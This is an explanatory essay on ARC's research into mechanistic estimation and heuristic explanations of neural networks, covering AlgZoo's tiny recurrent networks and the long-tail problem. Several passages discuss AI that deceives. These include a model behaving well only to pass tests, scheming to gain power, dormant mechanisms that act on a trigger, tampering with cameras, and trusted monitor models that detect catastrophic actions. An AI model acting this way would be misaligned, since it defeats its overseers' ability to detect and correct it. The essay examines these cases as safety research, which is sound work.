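The networks in the paper and the contest are untrained. One objection is that they therefore lack the learned structure ARC wants to explain, and that cumulant propagation succeeds because of this. When a neuron adds up many small, independent random contributions, the total is close to normally distributed, so the higher cumulants are small corrections. Training, however, could produce a neuron that responds only when three particular neurons are active together. Their three-way dependence might then determine whether the network fails, and widening the network would not make that dependence negligible.

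ARC accepts that its current methods rely on random weights and that specific higher-order dependencies can matter much more in a trained network. In an early experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, adjusting its weights to reduce a mechanistic estimate of the difference between the two networks' outputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

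Some versions of the method don't need random weights. Wu and colleagues cite Fischer and colleagues (2022), who used covariance propagation to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. That work shows that tracking means and covariances can be useful during training, but not that it captures the rare combinations that might cause a catastrophe.

ARC replies that random networks are the base case of something like a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so an estimator that works before training could receive new advice about which dependencies to track after each training step. Updating the advice would be the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder.

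ARC also argues that trained networks still contain plenty of unstructured detail, which interpretability researchers often leave unexplained after finding the main mechanism. One example is the noise left in the weight matrices of the small transformer that finds the largest number in a list. A method that can't handle such noise in a purely random network is unlikely to handle it in a trained one.

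This makes random networks a reasonable first test. Failure would count heavily against ARC's plan, but success would reveal little about whether anyone can find and describe learned structure. The test is also incomplete, since the published sampling-free methods performed worse than sampling at 32 layers. Moving the contest to trained networks would create another problem, because contestants could fit a predictor to many networks trained in the same way and score well without analysing how any of them work.

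The inductive step has had no comparable success yet. In the 2026 essay on ARC's research, an ARC researcher writes that finding good toy examples of structure in simple models of computation would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

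## Tiny networks trained to find the second-largest number

ARC has also looked directly for learned structure in very small trained networks. In January 2026, it published AlgZoo, a collection of these networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple algorithmic tasks on inputs with an exactly defined distribution. Their accuracy doesn't depend on facts about the outside world, so in principle someone could deduce it entirely from the weights.

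ARC thinks that researchers who hope to explain networks completely have spent too much effort on "partially understanding incredibly complex models" and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. It also argues that explaining these small networks is practically a prerequisite for explaining a large language model, because language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks. This doesn't strictly follow, because a language model might do the same task by a simpler mechanism. Still, it would be surprising if a model with billions of parameters were easier to explain than one with a few hundred.

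AlgZoo has four families of networks, one for each task. ARC has spent by far the most time on the family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 2, 5, 7, 3, 4, the right answer is the position of the 5.

### The recurrent network

Each network in this family is a recurrent neural network (RNN). It reads the list one number at a time and keeps a set of values, called the hidden state, which it updates after each number. A network with d hidden neurons that reads n numbers, x₀ to xₙ₋₁, works as follows:

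- h₀ = 0
- hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(Wʰʰhₜ + Wʰⁱxₜ), for t = 0 to n − 1
- scores = Wᵒʰhₙ

Here hₜ is the hidden state after t numbers. At every step, the same d weights in Wʰⁱ multiply the new number, and the same d × d weights in Wʰʰ multiply the old hidden state. At the end, the n × d weights in Wᵒʰ turn the hidden state into one score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer.

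A network with d neurons and n input numbers has d + d² + nd parameters. ARC has studied three such networks, one with two neurons and two inputs (10 parameters), one with four neurons and three inputs (32 parameters), and one with sixteen neurons and ten inputs (432 parameters). The inputs are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1.

### Ten parameters: six linear regions

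The smallest of the three networks takes two numbers as input, so the second-largest is the smaller one. The network gets about one input in 13,000 wrong. Let Δ be the score for position 1 minus the score for position 0. The network is right if Δ is negative when x₁ is larger than x₀ and positive when x₀ is larger.

When the set of active neurons is fixed, Δ is a linear function of the inputs, of the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, because ReLU passes positive numbers on unchanged. ARC divides the possible inputs into regions where the same neurons are active, then checks each region.

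ARC first rescales the neurons so that one, the plus neuron, has an input weight of exactly +1 and the other, the minus neuron, has an input weight of exactly −1. This doesn't change the network's output. Each neuron has a weight between −1 and 0 on its own previous value and a weight of at least 1 on the other's. The plus neuron raises the final score of position 0 relative to position 1, and the minus neuron does the reverse.

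Suppose x₀ is positive. After the first step the plus neuron holds x₀ and the minus neuron holds zero. After the second, the plus neuron holds ReLU(x₁ − px₀) and the minus neuron holds ReLU(rx₀ − x₁), where p is at most 1 and r is at least 1. There are three cases:

- If x₁ is above rx₀, only the plus neuron is active. The network chooses position 0, which is right because x₀ is smaller.
- If x₁ is below px₀, only the minus neuron is active. The network chooses position 1, which is also right.
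- If x₁ is between the two, both neurons are active and push Δ in opposite directions.

A negative x₀ leads to three similar cases, for six regions in all. The network can go wrong only in the two regions where both neurons are active, and it is always right there if a₀ and a₁ are equal. The signs and rough sizes of the weights don't guarantee equality, but training made them equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

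The errors therefore lie in two thin slivers beside the line x₀ = x₁, one in each of these regions. Each sliver has an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. Two independent normal inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, so the error rate is the slivers' share of the full circle:

(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the measured rate. The estimate takes only a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

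ARC also scored the explanation by surprise accounting, which adds the coincidences in an explanation to those it leaves unexplained:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 weights in Wʰʰ is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the 4 regions with one active neuron | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ are equal to within one part in 2¹¹ in each of the other 2 regions | 22 |
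| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains, because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that selected the network, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable claiming that it fully understands the network.

The total could be slightly lower, because the four comparisons in the second row of the table follow from checks in the first. For example, when x₀ is positive and only the plus neuron is active, a₀/a₁ equals p, and the first row includes the check that p is no larger than 1. Facts that follow from others in an explanation add no surprise, so about 36 bits should be enough.

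The analysis also shows how to build a perfect network by setting every weight to +1 or −1 in the same pattern of signs. The two neurons end at ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). For the inputs 3 and 5, the plus neuron ends at 2 and the minus neuron at 0, so the network correctly outputs position 0.

### Thirty-two parameters: approximate symmetries

Checking every region soon becomes impractical as networks grow. The smallest network has two neurons and two steps, so it allows at most 2⁴ = 16 combinations of active neurons, of which only six occur. The 32-parameter network allows up to 2¹², or 4,096, and the 432-parameter network up to 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸. Many of these combinations are impossible, but the number of regions still grows exponentially with depth, and each step of a recurrent network counts as another layer.

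Because of this growth, region-by-region checking fails both of ARC's standards. Each check adds surprise, and the total would far exceed ARC's upper limit for full understanding, which is the number of bits in the weights. For the 432-parameter network, that limit is below 14,000 bits at 32 bits per weight. The checks would also take much longer than sampling at any reasonable budget.

The 32-parameter network takes three numbers and correctly identifies the second-largest 98.5% of the time. ARC considered it already too deep to explain purely region by region and looked for approximate symmetries that would reduce the work.

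The task has a symmetry, because the second-largest of three numbers is the middle one and stays in the middle if all three change sign. In a network that shared this symmetry exactly, the regions would come in mirror-image pairs, and checking one of each pair would be enough. This would save computation. It would also reduce surprise, because the symmetry would explain why a result for one region also appeared in its mirror image.

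In a trained network, symmetries hold only roughly, so treating them as exact makes the estimate less accurate. Hilton's notes give two estimates of the network's accuracy, which exploit different symmetries and so use different amounts of computation. To test these estimates, ARC added random noise to the weights and averaged the squared error over the noisy networks. The estimates were about as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation, a much weaker result than for the ten-parameter network.

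ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network but is less sure than it is about the smaller one. Understanding is harder to judge when the symmetries are approximate, because noticing a symmetry adds surprise to the explanation, and the network's departures from that symmetry may leave more surprise unexplained.

As with the smaller network, ARC used the analysis to build a better one by hand. It is right 99.99% of the time.

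### 432 parameters: running maximums

The largest of the three networks has sixteen neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC looked for neurons whose values have a simple meaning, instead of checking regions. It found five in a group of neurons that get almost no input from the rest of the network. After rescaling, the weights among them are all close to 0, +1 or −1.

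Neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far. If x is the new number, their updates are approximately

- new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)
- new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4).

Suppose neurons 2 and 4 add up to M, the largest number so far, or 0 if no number has been positive. When the network receives the next number, x, neuron 2 becomes M and neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − M), the amount by which x exceeds M, or zero if it doesn't. Their sum is then the larger of M and x, which is the new maximum. Both neurons start at zero, so their sum equals this maximum at every step.

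Neurons 6 and 7 use these values:

- new neuron 7 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 − x)
- new neuron 6 = ReLU(neuron 2 − x).

Because ReLU(a − b) equals max(a, b) − b, neuron 7 holds the maximum of all the numbers so far, minus the latest one. Neuron 6 uses only neuron 2, which is one step behind, so it holds the maximum of all the numbers except the next-to-last, again minus the latest. ARC calls this kind of quantity a leave-one-out maximum.

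Neuron 1 leaves out the number before that:

new neuron 1 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 + neuron 6 − neuron 7 − x).

Neurons 2 and 4 supply the maximum so far. The difference between neurons 6 and 7 lowers this maximum to what it would be without the next-to-last number. That omitted number becomes third from the end when the new number arrives.

These are the values of the five neurons, under the rounded weights, as the network reads 2, 5, 7, 3, 4:

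| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

After the last number, neuron 7 has the value 3, because the maximum is 7 and the latest number is 4. Neuron 6 also has the value 3, so leaving out the input 3 doesn't change the maximum. Neuron 1 has the value 1, so leaving out the input 7 reduces the maximum to 5. This identifies 7 as the largest number and 5 as the second-largest.

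Leaving out a number generally changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the second-largest then becomes the maximum. This fails when fewer than two of the numbers are positive, because zero then replaces the second-largest. With ten inputs, this happens about 1% of the time.

ARC extended the idea by building a network with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99% of the time. This shows that leave-one-out maximums are a good way to do the task, but it doesn't explain why the trained network is right 95.3% of the time. The trained network has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, compared with 726 parameters in the hand-built one, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its own design. The hand-built network's accuracy also doesn't show which lists the trained network gets wrong.

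Three parts of the explanation are missing:

- Most of the other eleven neurons have many substantial connections, so ARC can't isolate them as it did the first five.
- Nobody has worked out how those neurons use the running maximums to find the position of the second-largest number.
- The weights are only approximately 0, +1 and −1. ARC hasn't accounted for the resulting errors, which matter more for neurons that depend on several others.

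The analysis therefore doesn't adequately estimate the network's accuracy. ARC expects that a successful estimate would have to combine an analysis of individual neurons with the symmetry-based checking it used on the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to carry out most of the analysis.

### The open challenge

ARC has challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy mechanistically, and does so as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. One run of the network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so to match 10,000 runs, a method would have to get within about 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy using about 29 million multiplications.

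Someone could get an accurate figure for a single network by luck, or by fitting the method to the known answer of 95.3%. ARC therefore suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy substantially, then averaging the method's squared error over many noisy versions. Averaging over networks trained from different random seeds would be a better test, but it would take more compute. AlgZoo includes five more networks of this design, and ARC says a good method should work on those too.

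Nobody appears to have met the challenge. The most detailed attempts are in the comments on ARC's announcement. One reader studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that the signals they receive from the hidden state depend almost entirely on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. A formula using these three quantities accounts for 99.2% of the variation, though nearer 95% in some cases. The reader called this "far from a complete explanation", as they had not examined ten of the neurons or worked out how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

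A second reader, Keane, replaced every input except the two largest with zero. The network was then right every time, which suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced the accuracy, so an explanation can't leave out most of the neurons.

Keane also found that the hidden state follows a spiral as the network reads the list. The output weights convert the position along the spiral into a position in the list. A shift about a quarter of the size separates cases where the largest number comes before the second-largest from cases where it comes after.

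Another commenter asked whether Keane could use this to estimate the network's accuracy, by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step when only two inputs are nonzero. This pattern is quite stable, so the later steps combine into a single linear calculation for each pair of positions.

This is closer to what ARC wants, but Keane gave no estimate of the accuracy and wasn't sure the work followed the brief. The calculation also covers only the two largest numbers, and the network makes no mistakes when it receives those alone. An estimate of its error rate would have to include the other eight numbers.

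A commenter on *Returning to ARC* claims, citing an AI-written summary, that a private tool called ATLAS computes the network's accuracy from its weights as 0.953019, exactly the figure obtained by sampling. The summary attributes the network's errors to cases where two numbers are too close in value for it to tell apart.

This doesn't show that the tool meets the challenge, because the summary doesn't compare error with computation across noisy or retrained networks. The exact match is also puzzling, because a sampled figure would normally differ from the true accuracy in the sixth decimal place unless it came from tens of billions of runs. A tool that sorted the errors from one set of runs into categories would match that set's accuracy exactly, but without deducing it from the weights.

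In the same discussion, Christiano wrote that ARC couldn't yet succeed "even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a "huge milestone". This seems to conflict with ARC's claim to understand the ten-parameter network fully. But he was describing ARC's search for methods that would scale to the largest models, so he may have meant that no such method could yet explain even a small network.

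In the talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* at the end of August, Hilton (2026) still described networks of this size as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret". Hilton presented matching sampling as a practical intermediate target and did not announce a solution.

### An automatic method for trained networks

Researchers got the AlgZoo results by studying individual networks by hand. They think they fully understood the network with 10 parameters and probably the one with 32, but not the one with 432. Each network needed a different approach. They checked regions for the first, exploited symmetries for the second and interpreted individual neurons for the third. ARC regards this work as a warm-up. Christiano says in *Returning to ARC* that ARC is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

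ARC's most successful automatic method, cumulant propagation, relies on wide layers and random weights, but the 432-parameter network is trained and only 16 neurons wide. The network also uses the same weights at all ten steps, which ARC expects to cause difficulty even when the weights are random.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it has access to the process that selected the weights, but the conjecture doesn't provide the method.

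The compressed description that ARC has proposed could serve as the advice. For the 432-parameter network, it might specify that the weights among the five understood neurons are close to 0, +1 or −1 and that the other weights are random. An estimator designed for random weights could then treat only those other weights as random.

ARC doesn't think this idea works quite as stated. A network could begin by putting its own weights through a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The structure that matters might then be in the function's output, and a description of the original weights wouldn't reveal it.

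Before ARC released AlgZoo, Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* proposed a test of ARC's progress. If ARC found one method that could explain several networks performing different algorithmic tasks, he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" and would have some hope that the method could extend to networks trained on real-world data. If ARC explained only networks that find the second-largest number, he would still be impressed but would want to examine the method before becoming much more optimistic. He was not very excited about explaining such networks one at a time.

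ARC's hand analyses don't pass this test, because they cover one task and use no common method. A solution to the 432-parameter challenge might not pass either, because it would only need to work on networks that find the second-largest number. To pass, the same method would also have to explain networks trained on other tasks, such as those in AlgZoo's other three families.

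## Memorised facts and the long tail of small mechanisms

A language model's behaviour, unlike the accuracy of AlgZoo's networks, depends on facts about the world. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, completes "Barack" with "Obama". A full account of why would include the 2008 presidential election, the political and economic conditions of the time, and the causes of those conditions. An explanation of the network can't include all that history. It only needs to go back as far as the training text, where "Obama" usually followed "Barack".

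A large model has learned a vast number of empirical regularities, along with many small procedures for using them. The long-tail problem is that if these together produce much of the model's behaviour, explaining its main mechanisms won't account for that behaviour.

### How much the largest mechanisms leave out

Suppose that a model has a million mechanisms and that each one reduces the loss by an amount proportional to 1/rank. The second most important mechanism then matters half as much as the first, and the thousandth matters a thousandth as much. The share that the top n mechanisms account for is

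(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000).

For the top thousand this is 7.49/14.39, or about 52%.

| Mechanisms explained | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 84% |
| 866,000 | 99% |

Each tenfold increase in the number explained adds about 16 percentage points. A team that had explained the top thousand would have to explain another 9,000 to gain the next 16 points, and 90,000 more to gain the 16 after that.

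The result depends heavily on how quickly importance falls off with rank. If importance were proportional to 1/rank², the top thousand mechanisms would account for 99.9% of the total, and the tail would hardly matter. Neither curve was measured in a real model.

Recent evidence for a heavy tail is indirect. In the small story-writing model from the 2026 work on crosscoders, weaker features together supplied most of the feature input to a typical neuron. But after the researchers changed how they trained the crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied most of it, which suggests that some of the tail came from the method used to describe the model. AlgZoo's 432-parameter network is far too small to have a million mechanisms, but it shows that explaining some parts of a network clearly can leave its accuracy unexplained.

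Ranking mechanisms by their effect on the loss can also put the most dangerous ones near the bottom. If a model misbehaves only in response to a trigger that never appears in training, the mechanism that detects the trigger has no effect on the training loss.

How much the long tail matters depends on what interpretability is for. A pragmatic researcher wants partial insight for a particular task, such as finding evidence that a model is misaligned, and explaining a few large mechanisms may be enough for that. Ambitious interpretability aims at a complete account, which has to include the tail. Christiano considers ARC's work close to ambitious interpretability, especially to research seeking explanations good enough to train a model against, though he thinks ARC's approach is significantly more likely to succeed. An explanation that covers only half of a model's behaviour would be a poor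 training target, because training could lower the estimated danger while leaving the unexplained half unchanged.

### Lookup tables as explanations

Surprise accounting, ARC's method of scoring explanations in bits, treats memorised facts quite leniently. Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 arbitrary facts, such as the surname that goes with each of 1,000 first names, and each surname could equally well have been any of 1,024. Every correct answer then carries 10 bits of surprise. With no explanation, the total is

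0 + 10,000 = 10,000 bits.

A lookup table that lists every pair moves all of this surprise into the explanation:

10,000 + 0 = 10,000 bits.

Listing only 400 of the facts takes 4,000 bits and leaves 6,000 bits of surprise, so the total is still 10,000. If the facts are arbitrary, we can't expect any explanation to do better, so the table is good enough. Selecting a network that gets all 1,000 right also takes 10,000 bits of optimisation, so the table meets ARC's definition of full understanding. The empty explanation also meets it, although only the table predicts which surname will come next.

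A rule shortens an explanation only if the facts follow one and it covers enough of them to offset the bits needed to state it. For example, suppose the past tenses of 1,000 English verbs would take 10 bits each to specify if they were arbitrary, but 900 of the verbs just add "-ed". If stating the rule takes 200 bits, the explanation needs about 464 more to specify which 100 verbs are exceptions and 1,000 to list their past tenses. The total is about 1,660 bits instead of 10,000. If the same rule covered only a dozen verbs, stating it would make the explanation longer, because listing their past tenses would take only 120 bits.

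A heuristic explanation doesn't have to be readable, which removes one part of the long-tail problem. It can include a table of a billion facts, even though a person would find that table useless as an explanation. The explanation's size grows with the amount the network has memorised, which is limited by what the weights can hold.

The table still leaves out how the network retrieves the facts. "Barack" can appear in too many sentences to list, so the explanation has to show that the network recognises the name and produces "Obama" across a wide range of contexts. If all 1,000 facts share one retrieval mechanism, explaining it once is enough. If the facts interfere with each other, or the network stores them in many different ways, the explanation has to describe many small mechanisms as well as the facts themselves.

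Tables can also record facts that need further explanation. If a model behaves well on 1,000 test prompts, someone could list the prompts and write "behaved well" beside each one. That list would be accurate even if the model behaved well only to pass the tests.

### Where empirical regularities end

Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, called empirical regularities his biggest fear about finding explanations. He noticed that the team often put off its hardest questions until it could deal with empirical regularities, and he came to suspect that the project was most likely to fail on this problem.

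His difficulty is deciding which patterns can be left unexplained. An explanation has to take as given that "Obama" follows "Barack", but if it can also take as given that the model behaves nicely whenever it is prompted to, the research has achieved nothing for safety. There has to be a boundary somewhere between these two cases, beyond which a pattern is complex enough to hide deception.

In 2025, ARC planned to build explanations without drawing this boundary explicitly. A loss function would measure an explanation's quality, including how important each part of the behaviour was to explain. A search algorithm would build up the explanation piece by piece, using a fixed percentage of the compute that trained the model. If the loss function was right, the search would find the important and easily explained parts first, and it would reach everything that could hide deception before it ran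 out of compute.

Matolcsi called this problem capacity allocation. The search should gain nothing by looking for reasons behind "Barack Obama". But it should easily find a decomposition of the model's good behaviour in tests, such as "the AI wants power" and "pretending to be nice in tests will help it get power", if that is how the AI reasons. He doubted that a formal language could meet both requirements.

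Simple memorised pairs are also easier to classify than much of what a model knows. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but has no theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better. A search rewarded for finding such explanations might use up its resources rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never learned. There would be no limit to this work, and the search might never reach the facts that reveal deception.

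Explaining only the model's cognition, and not its representation of the world, doesn't solve this. The two are probably hard to separate, and sometimes the representation of the world matters. For example, to estimate how often a model will encounter its signal for a coup, an explanation has to include the model's information about the situations in which people will use the model. The model's cognition may also contain endless features that the model can't explain either, as human psychology does.

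Matolcsi worries that a natural response, explaining only what the AI itself understands, treats the AI too much like a person and may not mean anything precise. He couldn't see how ARC's work on tiny networks would lead to such an explanation, since it makes no sense to ask what a network that finds the second-largest number "understands".

### Working backwards from a catastrophe

ARC also considered starting from the behaviour that matters most. It imagined a reliable detector that judges whether an action would be catastrophic. If the detector were as fast as the model, developers could use it to block bad actions, so ARC assumed it was too slow for that. One candidate for the detector was a weaker but trusted model that thinks for a very long time about each action.

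The untrusted model and the detector can then be treated as a single network, and the task is to explain why this network so rarely reports a catastrophe. Tracing that output backwards might show which parts of the untrusted model matter, and the search could ignore the rest. Matolcsi wrote that most of ARC's theoretical work in his last six months there relied on this assumption, but ARC had no plan for tracing the output back. It was also unclear whether a trusted model would remain trustworthy after thinking for so long, perhaps in discussion with many copies of itself.

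A commenter on his posts suggested making the whole question formal by having one neural network generate inputs from random numbers and another detect catastrophes. The probability of a catastrophe would then be a purely mathematical quantity. But the network that generates realistic inputs must have learned from real data, so an explanation of its outputs would still have to account for the same empirical regularities.

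The timing of the search creates a further difficulty. Most of the compute for a language model goes into pre-training, when the model learns to predict the next token and has no specific task such as guarding a diamond. ARC proposed explaining why the model predicts well, generally enough that the explanation could later be adapted to any specific behaviour, just as the model's abilities are. Matolcsi thought this was possible in theory but very daunting. If a developer wanted only to fine-tune a model it had trained years earlier, ARC would have missed the training and might have to ask for a new model.

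### Tools and agents outside the network

Some of what a model does depends on things outside it. If a model solves problems by running Python code, an explanation of its success has to include the fact that the Python interpreter works. If it searches the web, its answers depend on what people have written there.

Nobody can deduce the contents of the internet from a model's weights. While Matolcsi was at ARC, it concluded that an explanation should contain as much information about such things as the model does. He never understood how this fitted with ARC's other aim of explaining the model's real success rate. The model's information about its tools may explain why it predicts success, but its real success rate also depends on whether that information is accurate.

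Goal-based explanations, which ARC calls teleological, raise a similar problem. Most people can't trace how food gets to their local shop, but they expect to find it there because the staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves. In a world full of people and AI systems, Matolcsi sees no other concise way to explain many events, so he expects formal explanations to include goal-based steps.

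Taking such a step too far would defeat the purpose. In ARC's example of the diamond in the vault, someone could explain the pictures by saying that a very competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, but this explanation is just as good if the AI has tampered with the cameras. The same problem arises when the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the work, because "they pursued the goal they were given" doesn't explain how they achieved it. Matolcsi didn't know how much of this reasoning ARC could allow.

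### Two replies from ARC

Xu, who co-wrote ARC's founding paper, replied that training already solves a version of the allocation problem. A model doesn't have enough parameters to memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, and no programmer specifies which facts it should memorise and which it should derive from something more general. Gradient descent determines this just by reducing the loss. Xu hoped for a loss function for explanations that would work in parallel with training and treat a fact as basic only to the extent that the model does. An explanation would then have to account for deception, because a model that deceives intentionally does so for reasons.

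Matolcsi accepted that training allocates capacity well, though he was still surprised that it works. He wasn't convinced, because training rewards performance and scheming may add nothing to it. An explanation would have to use some of its capacity on the scheming while ignoring countless other things that also add nothing, and he saw no reason for a loss function to make that distinction.

The disagreement depends partly on the kind of deception. Xu's argument is fairly strong if a model behaves well in training because it is scheming, since the scheming helps to produce the good performance and an explanation of that performance has to include it. The argument is much weaker for a dormant mechanism that does nothing until a trigger appears, because an explanation could account for all of the model's performance in training without mentioning the mechanism.

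Hilton took several of the objections to mean "that seems incredibly daunting and ambitious", and he basically agreed. He wanted ARC to find specific points of disagreement and test them. He conceded that ARC couldn't avoid empirical regularities, but still thought they were no harder to deal with than the formal theory of explanation, and would be easier once such a theory existed. However, he had moved towards Matolcsi's view and thought ARC should work on both in parallel to some extent.

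### Christiano's 2026 revision

In a 2026 follow-up, Christiano wrote that ARC now had clearer and bolder answers. The main change concerns facts that follow from logic alone. In 2025, ARC had expected to accept some of these without explanation, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. This worried Christiano because the same allowance might let an explanation assume that the model is honest.

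ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system. Chess is such a system, since its rules and the players' programs determine every game. Given a model and a particular opponent, ARC should be able to predict from the weights that losing its queen makes the model, say, 96.2% less likely to win. This prediction should be more accurate than an estimate from playing many games. If ARC fails at this, it can't attribute the failure to empirical regularities.

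ARC also intends to remove the need to allocate capacity inside the network. It would learn a single network-sized π over the course of training to explain the model itself, rather than choosing arguments to explain particular behaviours. The estimator would use computing time to handle unstructured details.

Only facts about the data remain as empirical regularities. Christiano gives as one example, "When I type a mathematical expression into the calculator, I get an accurate result." ARC would represent these facts with the same kind of flexible models that machine learning uses, and would train them to predict quantities that arise during the computation. ARC would then take the facts as given and explain mechanistically how the network behaves.

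ARC still has to do some allocation, because it must decide which facts about the data to learn. Christiano wants roughly the facts that the model has learned. He argues that because the model learned by reducing its loss, the facts needed to predict the loss should include everything the model could have learned about its environment.

He also suggests deciding where regularities end by preferring simple facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up only a tiny set of the model's parameters. "This model always behaves nicely when we ask it to" is about as complicated as the model, because stating it requires specifying the model. It could be a fact about the data only if something had removed every input on which this particular model would have behaved badly, and no sensible learning method would adopt that hypothesis. The hope is to find a huge collection of simple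 facts, corresponding very roughly to a subset of the model's parameters, and derive the model's performance from them.

This is a better answer than a list of permitted regularities, but nobody has tried it on a trained language model. When it wrote its 2026 account, ARC had spent very little time on real-world data, though it thought the problem had become a series of bounded technical questions. A solution would probably need some prior assumption about the data, such as that the inputs come from passing random noise through a diffusion model (a network that turns noise into realistic samples) with unknown weights. Christiano expects that ARC could test its ideas quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. He thinks that if the programme fails, it will probably fail in those settings first.

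He mostly answers the point about successors by limiting what ARC promises. If an AI builds another AI, both the AI and its owners may be unsure whether the new one is aligned. ARC would offer alignment methods to AIs doing research, just as it does to human researchers, but it wouldn't guarantee that every future system is aligned. His reply doesn't settle how much of an explanation can rest on the goals of people or other agents.

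### Whether the revision escapes the long tail

The revised plan avoids the part of the problem that comes from wanting a short or readable explanation. An explanation as large as the network can include the memorised facts, and nobody has to read them. The plan also has a reasonable way to handle noise, since the many small, unrelated effects mostly cancel out.

Small learned mechanisms don't cancel in the same way. Training keeps a mechanism because it lowers the loss, so their effects tend to add up. Suppose an estimator leaves out 900,000 mechanisms of equal size. The total error would be 900,000 times the effect of one mechanism if they all lower the loss, but typically only about 950 times if their effects were random and independent, because random errors grow with the square root of their number. An estimator that treated the tail as noise would therefore noticeably underestimate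 the model's performance.

ARC has to find an explanation that includes the structure in the tail, using about as much compute as training did. If explaining a mechanism takes as much compute as training used to find it, the overall compute doubles, which ARC would accept. If it takes ten times as much, a complete explanation raises the overall compute elevenfold, and a search that used only as much compute as training would explain a tenth of the mechanisms. In the 1/rank example, the largest tenth account for 84% of the total, and the missing 16% would include any mechanism with little effect on the loss. Capacity allocation would then matter again, because the result would depend on which mechanisms the search explained first. The revised plan avoids that problem only if the explanation is exhaustive.

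The argument that explanations might be found this efficiently goes back to ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, which called finding them the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. At the time, ARC described its goal as relatively unambitious for interpretability, since an explanation didn't have to be small or make sense to people.

The simplest hope was that an explanation has no more parameters than the model. A simplified picture of training is trial and error, where each step tries random small changes to the weights and keeps one that lowers the loss. If each change to the weights requires no larger a change to the explanation, a similar random search should find the change to the explanation about as quickly. ARC thought an argument that worked for this kind of search could very plausibly extend to gradient descent.

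An explanation can be larger than the thing it explains. The Game of Life is a simulation on a grid in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. About 200 bits are enough to state the rules. Some regularity in the results might be due to a particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes more bits to describe than the rules do, and such patterns have no maximum size.

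The solution is to count the compute used to run the simulation. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can produce a strong correlation only if they often arise by chance from random cells. A search that examines random cells with as much compute as the simulation uses should therefore also find gliders. The revised conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more compute than finding and running the model. ARC had neither a strong argument that this holds in the worst case nor a compelling counterexample.

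ARC also argued that a failure here might reveal a deeper problem. Selecting good actions requires a way to distinguish a plan that keeps people safe from one that tampers with the sensors. If no efficient method can do this, even perfect labels for past cases wouldn't be enough to train a model to report the truth.

Tests for prime numbers provide a small example of this kind of separation. The number 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, but it passes Fermat's test with base 2 because dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, as it would if 561 were prime. The intermediate steps differ from those for a prime. The remainder for 2³⁵ is 263, and repeatedly squaring and taking the remainder gives 166, 67 and then 1. If 561 were prime, the last remainder before the first 1 would have to be 560, which is equivalent to −1. ARC wanted to know whether a mechanical procedure could turn a test that wrongly passes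 such numbers into a reliable one.

Mathematicians worked out the improved test by hand, so the example shows that a way to separate the two cases that takes little computation can exist, but not whether an algorithm would find it. ARC's recent results also leave this question open, because its automatic methods work on random networks, while its best explanations of trained networks came from people studying them one at a time. Christiano acknowledges that the revision makes the agenda look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. He denies that this merely hides the difficulty, because he believes those steps contain the hard part of the problem.

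### The insiders' odds

Christiano considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. Explaining the long tail of small mechanisms depends on a second claim, that explanations are not much harder to find than the phenomena themselves. He thinks this claim is less than 50% likely to be true.

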